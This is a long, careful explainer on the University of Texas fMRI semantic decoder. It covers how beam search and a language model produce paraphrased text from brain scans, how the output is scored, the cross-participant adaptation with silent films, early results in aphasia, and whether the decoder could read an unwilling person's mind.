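Antonello and colleagues tried to measure how much the rough noise model limits the decoder. They ranked the true text against many other texts for the same image and used repeated hearings of one story to approximate a perfect noise model. This approximation gained at least 1.2 bits on average over their improved 2024 decoder, which puts the true text about 2.3 times higher in the ranking. An approximation of a perfect encoding model gained 2.7 bits, which puts it about 6.5 times higher. The quality of the predictions therefore seems to matter more than how the decoder handles noise, although the comparison leaves out one of the three volunteers,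 whose responses to the repeated story were too inconsistent.

Published descriptions differ on whether the language model's probabilities count toward the final score. Sato and Kobayashi use them to choose the proposals, then rank the proposals by the Gaussian score. Suvakovic and colleagues describe a ranking that uses both the probabilities and the Gaussian score. Under the first scheme, GPT-1's probabilities would no longer matter once texts A and B had passed its filter, so A would lead by the full 7 to 1.

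### Keeping several texts at once

The decoder uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidate texts, called the beam, rather than only the best-scoring one. This reduces the risk that one early mistake will ruin the rest of the text. When a new word is due, GPT-1 generates several continuations for each candidate, the encoding model scores them all, and the best ones form the next beam. This repeats until the end of the scan.

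Accounts of the beam's size vary. On the podcast, Huth put it at 20 to 100 texts. *BrainLLM* (2023), a paper on a rival decoder, gives 200 for the Texas system, and Sato and Kobayashi used five. With 200 texts and, say, ten proposals for each, the decoder would make 2,000 comparisons per word, or four million for a ten-minute story of about 2,000 words. That is a lot of computing but feasible, and the decoder ran after the scan, so it didn't have to keep up with the speaker.

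Huth considers the beam important because the blood signal is slow. When the decoder first scores a word, it hasn't yet guessed the later words that also affect the same images. Part of the signal is therefore still unexplained, and the score is provisional.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the storyteller says "I got out of the car and slammed the door". After six words, the beam contains one text that ends in "bed" and another that ends in "car", and "bed" is ahead by 2 to 1. The decoder keeps both texts. If it had room for only one, it would discard "car" at this point. Over the next few words, the best continuation of "bed" mentions breakfast and the best continuation of "car" mentions a door. The "car" continuation fits the additional images six times better, so "car" now leads by 3 to 1.

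When a text that was behind moves into the lead, its earlier words replace those of the previous leader. Huth describes this as going back and correcting a mistake, though the decoder doesn't edit any text. The switch is possible only while the better text is still in the beam. *BrainLLM* points out that the words a person heard often drop out during the search, and the decoder can't then recover them. Most of the surviving texts also descend from the same few earlier texts, so they tend to share their early words, and the beginning of a passage becomes fixed as the search continues.

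Antonello and colleagues found that the search can also get stuck on a poor stretch of text, especially when the candidates have become unlike the training stories. The bad stretches differed between slightly altered versions of the encoding model, which suggests that they come more from quirks in how each version was fitted than from the brain data.

The researchers had to choose the number of voxels and the size of the beam, and Huth told the podcast that getting the system to work took quite a bit of trial and error. Adjusting a decoder until its output looks good risks fitting it to the test. According to Huth's methods form, the researchers did their exploratory work on one volunteer's scans from one test story, and finalized the procedure before they looked at the results for the other volunteers, stories and experiments.

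### Why the output is a paraphrase

The decoder produces whole words, but they may not be the words the person heard. It looks for a text whose predicted scan matches the real one, and many texts can have nearly the same predicted scan. For example, GPT-1 probably assigns similar numbers to "I turned out the lights" and "I switched off the lamp", so the encoding model predicts similar activity for both.

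In the two-voxel example, a third text, A′, might mean almost the same as A and predict 0.9 and 0.2. Its squared error is 0.01, compared with 0.02 for A. Even with the optimistic noise variance of 0.25, the scan is only 1.02 times as likely under A′ as under A. If the person heard A′ but the language model gives A twice the probability of A′, the decoder will choose A, which has the right meaning but the wrong wording.

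The slow signal adds to the effect. Single words blur together, but the idea they belong to may last for several seconds, which Huth considers long enough for fMRI to follow. The small vocabulary also contributes, because when a storyteller uses a word that isn't among the 4,668, the decoder can at best produce another word with a related meaning.

In one passage Huth read on the podcast, a woman goes upstairs to what had been a shared bedroom and says, "I turned out the lights and lay down on the floor". In the decoder's version, the narrator goes back to a dorm room, has no idea where the bed is, and says, "instead I lay down on the floor". The bedroom, the bed and the floor are all close to the original. The invented dorm room most likely came from GPT-1, which had been trained on many stories about people's youth. Once "dorm room" is in the text, it influences what GPT-1 proposes next,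 so one wrong detail can lead to several more that are consistent with it.

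## What the 2023 tests on three volunteers found

After training a decoder for each volunteer, the Texas team tested it on brain scans recorded during four tasks. The volunteers listened to new stories, silently imagined telling stories, watched silent films, and listened to two stories at once. The decoders did better than chance on every task and were more accurate on heard stories than on imagined stories or films.

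### Three samples of decoded text

In the driver's licence example quoted earlier, the decoder turned "I don't have my driver's license yet" into "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". It got the topic right, and the sense that something hasn't happened. But it changed "I" to "she", and someone without a licence may already have started learning to drive.

In another story that UT Austin quotes, the speaker says "I didn't know whether to scream, cry or run away" and "Instead, I said, 'Leave me alone!'" The decoded version begins "Started to scream and cry", continues "and then she just said", and ends "I told you to leave me alone". The last three words match the speaker's. However, the decoded text describes someone starting to scream, which the speaker only thought about doing, and it leaves out running away.

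Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* gives a longer passage, in which someone gets up from an air mattress at night. The speaker "pressed my face against the glass of the bedroom window", expected to see eyes staring back, and found only darkness. In the decoded text, the narrator walks up to the window, opens the glass, stands on tiptoe and sees nothing. The decoder kept the window, the empty view and, this time, the "I". It left out the mattress and the imagined eyes, which removes most of what made the moment frightening, and added the tiptoes.

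These samples are probably more accurate than the decoder's usual output. UT Austin says in its caption to a similar set that the researchers "manually selected" the samples to demonstrate typical behaviour, and an NPR report, Michigan Public's *A decoder that uses brain scans to know what you mean — mostly* (2023), adds that many decoded passages contained errors.

The decoder made some kinds of error regularly. Huth said at a press briefing that it "doesn't know who is doing what to whom", and Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* reports that the researchers didn't know why it had such trouble with pronouns. The cause may be the same as for paraphrases, since the predicted scans for "I opened the door" and "she opened the door" are probably nearly the same. The decoder also missed the names of people and places, according to Scientific American. That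 is less surprising, because each name is rare in the training stories and "Sarah" in one story is a different person from "Sarah" in another, so an encoding model can learn little about them.

### Scoring a paraphrase

Samples can't show how well the decoder does on average, so the team used several automatic measures, most of them from research on speech recognition and machine translation. The same text can score very differently on different measures, as the driver's licence sentence shows.

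Word error rate is the number of changes needed to correct the decoded text, divided by the number of words in the real text. The real sentence has seven words, the decoded one has ten, and the only word they share is "yet". To correct the decoded sentence, an editor would have to replace six words and delete three:

word error rate = (6 + 3) / 7 = 129%

The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The passage about screaming has a lower rate, 81% (13 changes for 16 words), but that is still very high for a text that most people would call a fair paraphrase.

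BLEU-1 is the share of decoded words that also occur in the real text, in any order, with a deduction if the decoded text is too short. The licence sentence scores 1/10, or 0.10. The passage about screaming scores 8/17, or 0.47, because "scream", "cry", "said" and several other words appear in the original.

METEOR considers two shares together: precision P, the share of decoded words that have a match in the real text, and recall R, the share of real words that have a match in the decoded text. It also accepts different forms of a word and synonyms. "Has" can therefore match "have", which makes two matches with "yet", so P is 2/10 and R is 2/7. The standard formula combines them in a way that favours recall:

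10PR / (R + 9P) = 0.27

METEOR then lowers the score if the matched words are scattered. Here they are as scattered as possible, so METEOR halves the score to 0.14.

None of this gives any credit for "driver's license" and "learn to drive" being about the same thing. BERTScore does, because it compares the lists of numbers that a language model gives the words in context. In the version that Suvakovic and colleagues used, the score is

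BERTScore = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the list for the *i*th of the *n* words in the real text, yⱼ is the list for the *j*th decoded word, and cos measures similarity and equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. BERTScore pairs each real word with the decoded word most like it, then averages the similarity of the pairs. "Have" would probably pair with "has", "don't" with "not", and "driver's" with "drive". "I" would most likely pair with "she", with only a small drop in the score, even though pronoun errors like this can change who a story is about.

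### The scores for heard stories

Later papers quote the decoder's scores on one ten-minute story, "Where There's Smoke". Science News gives the word error rate as 92% to 94%. In *BP-GPT*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) list the other three scores for each volunteer as a benchmark for their own decoder. Each score is an average over 20-second windows of the story. The last column below comes from *MapGuide*, for which Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) reran the Texas decoder and measured how far its BERTScore was above chance.

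| Volunteer | BLEU-1 | METEOR | BERTScore | Standard deviations above chance in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.162 | 0.808 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.243 | 0.168 | 0.810 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 0.170 | 0.812 | 15.2 |

A BLEU-1 score of about 0.24 means that roughly one in four decoded words appears somewhere in the corresponding 20 seconds of the story. Each 20-second window contains about 60 words, and many of the matches must be words such as "I", "the" and "and", which appear in almost any window.

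Even unrelated English sentences get a high BERTScore, because the language model used for scoring treats their words as fairly similar. The decoder's score of 0.81 therefore doesn't mean that it got 81% of the meaning. Suvakovic and colleagues built a different decoder that failed almost completely, with a BLEU-1 of 0.003 over a whole story, and its BERTScore was still 0.772. When Chen and colleagues gave their own system the real text instead of a scan and had it write the text out again, it scored only about 0.84. These figures come from different systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few hundredths on this scale is a large difference.

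### Well above chance and mostly wrong

A decoder with a language model will get some words right without any brain data, because it writes ordinary English. Its score should therefore be compared with the scores of other plausible texts rather than with zero. The researchers generated 200 random word sequences, scored them against the real story, and expressed the decoder's advantage in standard deviations, which describe how widely the random scores were spread. On all four measures, including word error rate, every volunteer's decoder did at least 4.8 standard deviations better than the random average.

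That is strong evidence that the scans helped, but it shows little about how good the text was. In an invented example, if the random sequences had an average word error rate of 96% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, a decoder with a rate of 93% would be ten standard deviations better than chance. An editor would still have to change nearly all of its text. The standard deviation is small because each rate is an average over a whole story.

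Scientific American reports that, within a story, the decoder captured meaning better than chance at 72% to 82% of time points. At the other 18% to 28%, the decoded text was no closer to the story than text produced by chance could have been. UT Austin's "about half the time" refers to close matches, a stricter standard than beating chance.

Shalev (2026), in *Simulated transcranial ultrasound of human language cortex*, made a more demanding comparison in a rerun on the same three people. The decoder's language model wrote 4,000 texts without brain data, and Shalev used BERTScore to compare how close these and the decoded text were to the real words. For the median 20-second window, the decoder scored 4.6 to 5.7 bits above a text written without brain data, depending on the volunteer. This means that roughly 30 to 60 of the 4,000 texts were at least as close to the real words as the decoded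 text, which was therefore in about the top 1%. The rerun gave the decoder the most favourable word timing available, which would have helped it.

The scores may also depend on the story. Suvakovic and colleagues tried to reproduce the original method for volunteer 3 and tested it on three other stories. METEOR ranged from 0.121 to 0.148 and BLEU-1 from 0.168 to 0.191, all lower than that volunteer's scores in the table. Differences in how they trained the decoder could explain some of the gap, but the original test story may also be easier to decode than the other three.

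Scientists outside the team had mixed views of the results. Anna Ivanova of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Scientific American that they were "better than anything we had before in fMRI language decoding", though much work remained. Martin Schrimpf of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne thought they looked "really good" and credited the language model, since earlier attempts with AI had stalled. Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist at the Vision Institute in Paris, was less impressed, saying in MIT Technology Review's *Brain scans can translate a person's thoughts into words* (2023) that the AI model "makes up sentences from vague information" about their general subject.

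Ivanova's and Brette's comments are compatible. Earlier fMRI decoders had mostly chosen from lists or produced single words, so even a vague account of a continuous story was a large advance. Brette's description also fits the samples well, since the invented tiptoes are the sort of detail a language model would add to a scene at a window.

### Decoding from one part of the brain

The team also tested which parts of the cortex the decoder needed by running it separately on three areas: the speech network, a large association region where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet, and the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. According to NIH, the decoder did much better than chance by most measures with any one of them. Using only the association region or only the prefrontal cortex, it recovered most of the word sequences that it found using the whole brain.

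NIH takes this to mean that each area separately represents words and phrases. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2022) add in their conference abstract, *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, that they could decode language from several networks in each hemisphere, which agrees with the balance between left and right in the 2016 maps. The areas don't seem to be completely interchangeable, though. Maher (2023), a biomedical engineering researcher at the University of Sydney, notes in *How close are we to reading minds?* that the most accurate predictions needed data from several regions. That could be because the regions hold somewhat different information, or just because more voxels help average out the noise.

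This duplication would be useful in a patient, because damage to one area might leave enough signal in another. The study didn't test this, as all three volunteers had intact brains. Leaving a healthy region out of the analysis doesn't show what would happen if it were damaged, because the rest of the brain was still receiving its output during the scan.

### Stories told in silence

To help someone who can't speak, a decoder has to work on language that the person produces. The researchers asked the volunteers to imagine telling five stories they had rehearsed, each about a minute long. The decoders had never been trained on imagined speech, so they would work only if silently telling a story produced some of the same brain activity as hearing one.

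The decoder worked at least partly when volunteers imagined a story, since the decoded text was enough to identify it. Scientific American reports that accuracy was lower than for heard stories but still better than chance.

Picking one story out of five, like choosing between sentences in the study by Pereira and colleagues, is much easier than writing the story down. A guess would be right one time in five, and if only one story involved a dog, a few words about an animal might be enough to identify it. Yang and colleagues treat identifying a candidate as a separate task from reconstructing meaning. In Shalev's rerun, programs that only had to check a supplied text against a scan reached their target with 11 or 12 minutes of training data, while the decoder needed between 3.2 and 6.6 hours to reach its own, mainly because writing a text of the published quality takes about four more bits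 of evidence. Shalev used heard speech, but the same distinction applies to imagined stories.

Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University, a co-author of the noun studies from 2008 and 2010, told NPR that the Texas team was attempting to "decode more freeform thought", and predicted that the general approach would one day help explain mental illness. Rainer Goebel, who heads the cognitive neuroscience department at Maastricht University and uses fMRI for brain-computer interfaces, was much less impressed by the results for imagined stories and silent films. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, he called this work "rather exploratory with little data" and said it produced many more errors than decoding heard speech.

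Goebel's reading seems closer to the evidence. A rehearsed one-minute story is an unusually orderly thought, with a fixed beginning and end, and the volunteers were trying to keep it steady. The test shows that a decoder trained on listening can pick up something from silent narration, but not how it would perform with a patient who was working out what to say.

### Films without words

The four silent films were short animations, which MIT Technology Review describes as Pixar videos with no dialogue. Huth told NPR, "We didn't tell the subjects to try to describe what's happening", but the decoder still produced a kind of description.

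A silent film has no correct transcript, so the team compared the decoded text with the descriptions that narrators record for visually impaired audiences. Freeman reports that the two were significantly more similar than chance would predict. The comparison may have underestimated the decoder's accuracy, because a narrator chooses what to mention and how, and even a perfect account of what a viewer noticed would differ from the narrator's.

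Huth was more surprised by this result than by the one for imagined speech, and took it as evidence that the decoder works above the level of language. But people who watch a film in silence may well narrate it to themselves, so the decoder could have been picking up inner speech, as it did with the imagined stories. The volunteers weren't told to narrate, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

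Another, simpler explanation is that parts of the cortex that respond to a description of someone running may also respond to the sight of it. The training stories described people, places and actions, so a decoder could use that overlap whether or not the viewer put anything into words. The test can't tell these explanations apart, so it's unclear whether the decoder was reading language.

### Two stories at once

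When two people talk at the same time, a listener can follow one and largely ignore the other. To make use of this, Tang and colleagues played the volunteers a recording of two speakers telling different stories simultaneously. They played it more than once and told the volunteers to attend to a different speaker each time.

The Texas decoder reconstructed whichever of the two stories the volunteer was attending to. The sound was identical in every repetition, so any consistent change in the decoded text had to come from the listener. A decoder that followed only the sound would have produced the same text each time, or a mixture of both stories. Scimex's *Mind-reading device can tell the story you're imagining*, which carries the publisher's press release, describes the same outcome.

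The two-story test is the neatest of the four designs, because each story acts as the control for the other. It also makes the results from heard stories seem slightly better evidence about thought, since the decoder's output depended on what the listener was taking in. In separate tests, volunteers could spoil the decoding of a single story by concentrating on something else. But the volunteers were following instructions, and they were still attending to someone else's words.

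### Whether three volunteers are enough

In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh said she enjoyed reading the study but pointed out that it "only used 3 participants", each of whom needed 16 hours in the scanner. Three would be far too few for many brain-imaging studies, because researchers often take a short recording from each person and look for an effect in the group average. In a group of three, one unusual person could produce the whole effect.

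Each volunteer in the Texas study had a separate decoder, so the results don't depend on a group average. Each volunteer's test is a complete experiment, and the other two are replications. They are fairly good replications because the team had first settled its procedure on one volunteer's scans. If each experiment had a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk that all three would be false positives is about 1 in 8,000, and the actual results were much further from chance than that.

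Jalouzot and colleagues trained decoders on recordings from all eight people in the public dataset, separately and together. Pooling the recordings didn't improve accuracy for individuals, and sometimes reduced it with large models. They concluded that, for decoding, scanner time is better used to record more hours per person than to record more people, at least with a group of this size.

The study shows well enough that the method can work, but the objection is right that three volunteers are too few to show how many people it would work for. If the method works in a fraction *p* of the population, the probability that it would work in all of three people chosen at random is *p*³. That is one in eight if it works in half of people, and about one in twenty if it works in 37%. So the method could fail in most people and still have worked in all three volunteers.

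The three volunteers were laboratory members with unusually consistent scans, not a random sample. Even among them, results varied. In the rerun by Zhao and colleagues, volunteer 3 was about twice as far above chance as volunteer 2. Jalouzot and colleagues measured how often their own decoder ranked the right passage in its top ten out of about 2,000. The three averaged 27%, but volunteer 3 reached 36%, so the other two must have averaged under 23%. Five people with less data averaged 6%. Because they had only about four hours of training each, compared with 13.5 for the three, these data don't show how much of the gap is due to differences between people.

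Patients could differ from the volunteers in more basic ways. A stroke may damage the areas that process language and disturb the blood flow that the fMRI signal depends on. A patient may also be unable to follow hours of stories or lie still while listening. David Moses, who works on speech implants at the University of California, San Francisco, told NPR that an advantage of the MRI method is that "No one has to get surgery". But the team hadn't shown that the method would work for people who would otherwise need surgery.

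Goebel thought the number of errors was "very bad" for a communication device, because a locked-in patient, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, above all needs a device that doesn't produce false statements. The Texas decoder's mistakes come out as fluent English, so a nurse or relative could miss an error they would have noticed in a garbled sentence. A patient whose "I" had become "she" might have no way to tell them it was wrong.

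## Adapting the decoder to a new person in about an hour, 2025

According to NIH, a decoder trained on one volunteer in the 2023 study could not decode another's scans. Tang and colleagues made a weaker claim in their 2022 abstract, that decoders trained on other people's data did "substantially worse". Either way, every new user would have needed a full course of training.

In The Daily Texan's *UT researchers develop AI brain decoder with promising uses for aphasia patients* (2025), Huth described the obstacles for patients, who would have to come back for more than a dozen sessions and understand the podcasts. Some people with aphasia, a language disorder that can follow a stroke or come with a degenerative disease, can't understand them.

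Tang and Huth addressed both problems in "Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities", published in *Current Biology* in February 2025. Their method adapts decoders trained on other people to a new person, using about an hour of scans recorded while that person watches short silent films.

### Why a decoder doesn't fit a second brain

Software can largely correct for differences in the size and folding of people's brains. Differences in function are harder to correct for, because the same fold can do different jobs in different people. Tang and Huth (2026) explain in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* that people have much the same set of specialised regions, but not in exactly the same places. The areas that respond to meaning vary more in position than those for sound or movement.

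One volunteer might have a patch of cortex that responds to talk about family next to one that responds to talk about money. A second person might have both patches, but with the border between them a centimetre further back. The first person's decoder would then interpret some of the second person's "money" voxels as "family" voxels, and might turn a story about a loan into one about an uncle.

Some earlier methods did transfer between people, such as the 2010 noun classifier by Just and colleagues. But ranking 60 nouns can depend on broad distinctions, such as food versus shelter, and the broad layout of these distinctions in the brain is similar across people. Writing continuous text probably depends much more on the fine layout.

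### How the converter works

Tang and Huth call the new user the goal participant and the people scanned earlier the reference participants. They borrowed the basic idea from researchers who had transferred decoders for visual images between people.

The reference participants listen to many hours of stories, and the researchers train a decoder for each of them in the usual way. Then the reference participants and the goal participant all hear or watch the same short set of stories or films. This gives the researchers a scan of each person's brain for every moment of a film.

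From these pairs of images they train the converter, a set of linear models that predicts the reference brain's activity from the goal participant's. For one voxel in the reference brain, the prediction is

r̂(t) = γ₁g₁(t) + γ₂g₂(t) + γ₃g₃(t) + …

Here g₁(t), g₂(t) and so on are the signals in the goal participant's voxels at time *t*, and each γ is a weight that the converter learns. Unlike an encoding model, the converter needs no delays, because it compares one blood signal with another and the two lag by roughly the same amount. It can therefore match the brains image by image.

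In an invented example, the reference voxel responds to food, and the new person's brain has two voxels. The first responds to both food and tools, and the second only to tools.

| Moment in the film | New person, voxel 1 | New person, voxel 2 | Reference voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone eats | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Someone hammers a nail | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Someone cracks a nut with a hammer and eats it | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

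Weights of 1 and −1 reproduce the last column exactly. If the new person later hears a story and the two voxels' responses are 0.9 and 0.2, the converter predicts 0.7 for the reference voxel, a fairly strong response to food. It predicts every other reference voxel the same way. Together, the predictions estimate the scan the reference participant would have produced on hearing that story, and the reference participant's decoder turns this estimate into text.

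The converter only needs two people to have seen the same thing. It doesn't need a transcript or a description of what the film shows, so a film without words can help adapt a language decoder.

An hour can be enough because the converter only has to match activity in the new brain to activity in the reference voxels. An encoding model trained from scratch has to learn what every voxel responds to, and if nobody in the films goes sailing, it gets little evidence about boats. With the converter, if activity in a group of the new person's voxels rises and falls with activity in the reference voxels that respond to travel, the decoder can use everything the long training established about those reference voxels, including how they respond to boats.

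An hour of scanning still yields only 1,800 images, while a brain has tens of thousands of voxels that could serve as predictors. In their 2026 paper, Tang and Huth use ridge regression to deal with this, as the team does for its encoding models.

### Scores with stories and with silent films

Tang and Huth (2024) tested the converter on three people in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, a conference version of the work. They treated each person in turn as the newcomer and used the other two as references. All three had already listened to ten hours of stories in the scanner, so the researchers could also train a full decoder on the same person and compare the two methods.

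To train the converters, the researchers had scans of each person taken during 320 minutes of stories and 70 minutes of silent films. For the test, the newcomer listened to a story they hadn't used to train the decoders or the converters. They decoded scans from single hearings, not an average of several. They combined the two reference decoders on each scan, which made the output less sensitive to the quirks of either reference brain.

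The researchers first tested whether a decoder that borrowed from other people's data would do better than one trained from scratch on the same amount of data. They tried about 8 to 128 minutes of stories and about 8 to 64 minutes of film. The films were silent, so the researchers transcribed their audio descriptions to get the words needed to train a language decoder from scratch. The decoders that used the converter did better with both stories and films.

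They then compared 70 minutes of each kind of material with full training. The scores are based on BERTScore, averaged over the test story.

| Decoder | Scans from the person being decoded | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted with stories | 70 minutes | 9.2 |
| Adapted with silent films | 70 minutes | 8.3 |
| Trained in full on that person | 10 hours | 15.3 |

The decoder adapted with films achieved 54% of the fully trained decoder's margin over chance, with about an eighth of the scanning time. UT Austin's description of the method as "leading to similar decoding at a fraction of the time" is generous, since Tang and Huth themselves wrote that the adapted decoders recovered the story's meaning less precisely and less consistently. The further loss of accuracy matters because even the fully trained decoder made many errors.

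The small gap between films and stories is more impressive. The converter trained on spoken stories led by only 0.9 standard deviations, though one might expect a large advantage because the test was also on a spoken story. With three participants, even that difference may not mean much.

Huth concluded from the result that "Our brain treats both kinds of story as the same", which goes further than the data. In the 2026 paper, maps of meaning that the researchers made with the help of silent films differed from story-based maps in the visual and auditory cortex but were similar in most other regions. The converter needs only enough overlap to align two brains, and inner narration could again account for some of that overlap.

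Borrowing from other people should help less as a person's own data accumulate. In the 2026 paper, the benefit did shrink for stories, but some remained after more than three hours of data. This may partly explain why Jalouzot and colleagues gained nothing from pooling several people's recordings, since they already had many hours from their main participants.

The converter also raises a privacy concern, because a person who agrees to be scanned while watching cartoons may not expect the recordings to help decode language. Tang and Huth called for new rights and regulations partly for this reason.

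### Why films matter for people with aphasia

About a million people in the United States have aphasia, which causes trouble producing words, understanding them, or both. Tang and Huth point out that the two problems often occur together. Many people who might benefit from a decoder would therefore struggle with the hours of stories that the 2023 training required. With the 2025 method, they only have to watch an hour of Pixar shorts.

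Aphasia can also get worse. Maya Henry, who directs the Aphasia Research and Treatment Lab at UT Austin, told The Daily Texan that a person with primary progressive aphasia, the degenerative form, could become completely mute in as little as four years. Someone with this form might be able to use a training procedure for longer if it doesn't depend on understanding speech.

The decoder's focus on meaning could also be an advantage over a speech implant for people with aphasia. An implant that detects attempted mouth movements is most useful to a person who has the words but can't move the muscles. People with aphasia often report that they know what they want to say but can't find the words, so they may attempt the wrong movements or none at all. A decoder that starts from the idea could in principle supply the missing words.

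This can work only if a patient's brain still represents ideas after the stroke in a form the decoder can use. The participants in the 2025 study were neurologically healthy, so Tang and Huth ran analyses that mimicked the patterns of damage seen in aphasia to get some indication of what might happen in patients. According to UT Austin, the decoder could still turn the remaining activity into continuous text about the story the person was following.

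That was encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a simulated lesion leaves the rest of the brain working normally, and a real brain may reorganise after a stroke. Also, if healthy viewers' responses to a silent film depend partly on inner narration, a person who can't narrate may respond differently, and the converter would have less to match.

Only tests on people with aphasia could show whether the decoder worked for them, and the team was already working with Henry to find out when the paper appeared. Henry told The Daily Texan that the next step was to recruit people with aphasia to take part in decoding experiments and contribute their ideas about the technology. Tang had a research fellowship for this work, running from September 2024 to August 2027, according to NIH's *Assessing semantic encoding and decoding models in stroke-induced aphasia*.

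### First results after a stroke

The first results appeared in September 2025 on a conference poster, *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, by Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025), including Henry and Huth. The team scanned two people with aphasia after a stroke and three healthy people for comparison. One patient had mild to moderate aphasia that mostly affected producing language. The other had severe aphasia that affected both producing and understanding language, and also had difficulty controlling the movements of speech.

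The patients and healthy participants each watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories. The healthy participants also listened to many more stories, which the researchers used to train the decoders. The researchers then transferred the decoders to the patients using a functional alignment like the one in the 2025 paper. When the patients watched new films and listened to new stories, the decoders recovered the gist of both.

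The researchers also compared the patients' maps of meaning with those of the healthy participants. In the parts of the cortex that the stroke had spared, the same regions responded to meaning in both groups, and the arrangement of concepts within them was consistent with the healthy maps. The method depends on this similarity because a converter can only match patterns that both brains have.

Two patients are enough to show that decoding after a stroke is possible, but the published abstract has no scores, so it's hard to tell how much the stroke reduced accuracy. The alignment used three hours of stories as well as the films, so the results don't show that an hour of silent film would have been enough for the patient with severe aphasia, the kind of person the films are meant for. The patients were also watching or listening, not trying to say something of their own.

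A preprint from April 2026, *Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke*, describes decoders that produced continuous text about what people with different kinds of aphasia were hearing about, seeing or imagining. The 2025 poster covered only films and stories.

The preprint also reports that people with and without aphasia processed similar amounts of non-linguistic information and organised concepts in largely the same way during non-linguistic tasks. These findings support using films to adapt the decoder. They don't show that the patients processed language normally, but this kind of decoder may not require that.

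### A team at two universities

Huth has since returned to the University of California, Berkeley, where he had worked on the earlier maps of meaning. The 2025 poster listed him at Texas, but the paper on cortical mapping, published on 3 September 2026, lists him in Berkeley's departments of statistics and neuroscience. Tang remains at UT Austin, now in the Department of Speech, Language, and Hearing Sciences, also Henry's department.

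Tang and Huth's 2026 paper uses the same kind of converter in the opposite direction, to map the brain rather than decode text. The converter predicts the new person's activity from the reference participants' activity. The researchers multiply the reference participants' encoding model by the converter to get an encoding model for the new person. If a reference voxel has a weight of 0.8 for food, and the converter gives that voxel a weight of 0.5 in predicting one of the new person's voxels, the reference voxel contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the new voxel's weight for food. The new voxel's full weight for food is the sum of the contributions from all the reference voxels.

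They tested this on four healthy people, again treating each in turn as the newcomer, and compared the results with a model trained on five separate hours of the newcomer's own data. An ordinary encoding model trained on 24 minutes of stories gave a blurred map, in which regions that the five-hour model linked separately to social, mental, violent and personal concepts all appeared as social. The model that also used other people's data, with the same 24 minutes from the newcomer, recovered most of the distinctions. With 20 minutes of silent film instead, it still captured many of them.

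The researchers used each model to identify the 20 words, out of 10,470, that should activate a given voxel most. The borrowed models' lists could share more than 10% of their words with the five-hour model's, compared with 0.19% by chance. So even the better short-scan maps are approximate, at least for single words.

Better encoding models could also improve decoding. The borrowed models improved with more data from each reference participant and with more reference participants, although going from one to two helped more than adding a third. This approach is convenient for patients, because healthy volunteers can do the extra hours in the scanner.

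## Can it read an unwilling person's mind?

The Texas team said in 2023 that it could not. In a list of questions and answers published with the study, UT Austin addressed whether an authoritarian regime could secretly use the decoder on political prisoners, or an employer on its staff. It replied that the decoder needs long training on a willing person, in a facility with large, expensive equipment, and that even someone who had completed the training could block it by thinking about something else.

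The 2025 method cut the training to about an hour, but the decoder needs a scanner and a person who lies still and pays attention, so secret use remains very unlikely. The result for a person under threat is harder to predict, because the volunteers in the 2023 tests were free to resist.

### Naming animals to block the decoder

Huth's team was delighted when the decoder first worked, but then found it "kind of scary", Huth said in an article carried by Medical Xpress (2023). The researchers then looked for things it couldn't do.

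In the resistance tests, volunteers with fully trained decoders listened to a story while silently naming and imagining as many animals as they could, or while silently telling themselves a different story. NIH reports that the decoder could not reproduce the story they were hearing in either case. Medical Xpress describes the output during the animal task as nonsense, and UT Austin says the volunteers blocked the decoder "easily and completely". These are descriptions rather than scores, so the output could still have contained a few correct phrases.

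Such tasks work because a second train of thought changes the scan that the decoder is trying to match. In the invented two-voxel example from earlier, the scan read 1.0 and 0.2, and text A, which was correct, beat text B by about 7 to 1. Suppose that naming animals halves the response to the story and adds 0.6 to the second voxel:

| | First voxel | Second voxel | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
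| Scan while naming animals | 0.5 | 0.7 | |
| Text A predicts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 |
| Text B predicts | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10 |

With the same noise variance of 0.25, the scan now favours the wrong text by about 2.3 to 1. A task that involves less meaning, such as counting, would probably be a weaker defence, because it should have less effect on the voxels that respond to meaning.

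The tests are good evidence that a listener can stop the decoder from recovering speech. But the speech came from a podcast whose words the researchers already knew, whereas a prisoner would want to protect a memory or a plan. Naming animals should help protect those too, since it gives the decoder something else to decode, but the volunteers who tried it had no secret to keep and no reason to be afraid. They were also members of the laboratory, so they probably understood better than most people what would confuse the decoder.

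### Cooperation without consent

Huth and colleagues concluded that a person's cooperation is crucial for both training and using the decoder, according to Scimex. They added that policies to protect mental privacy might be needed, depending on how the technology develops. Tang wanted such policies while the technology was still early, and told UT Austin that "regulating what these devices can be used for is also very important".

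Cooperation here means lying still, listening, and not thinking about something else. People usually do this because they have agreed to take part, but they might also do it because someone has threatened them or their family. The experiments show that the decoder needs this cooperation but can't show that it must be given freely, so UT Austin's flat "No" to the question about political prisoners goes further than the evidence.

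Edmund Lalor, a neuroscientist at the University of Rochester who wasn't involved in the study, considered the threat to privacy minimal. He told The Columbian that scientists were "very, very far away" from quickly reading anyone's mind without the person's knowledge. That still seems right, but it doesn't rule out use in an interrogation, which can be slow and done with the person's knowledge.

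### How much training a person has to sit through

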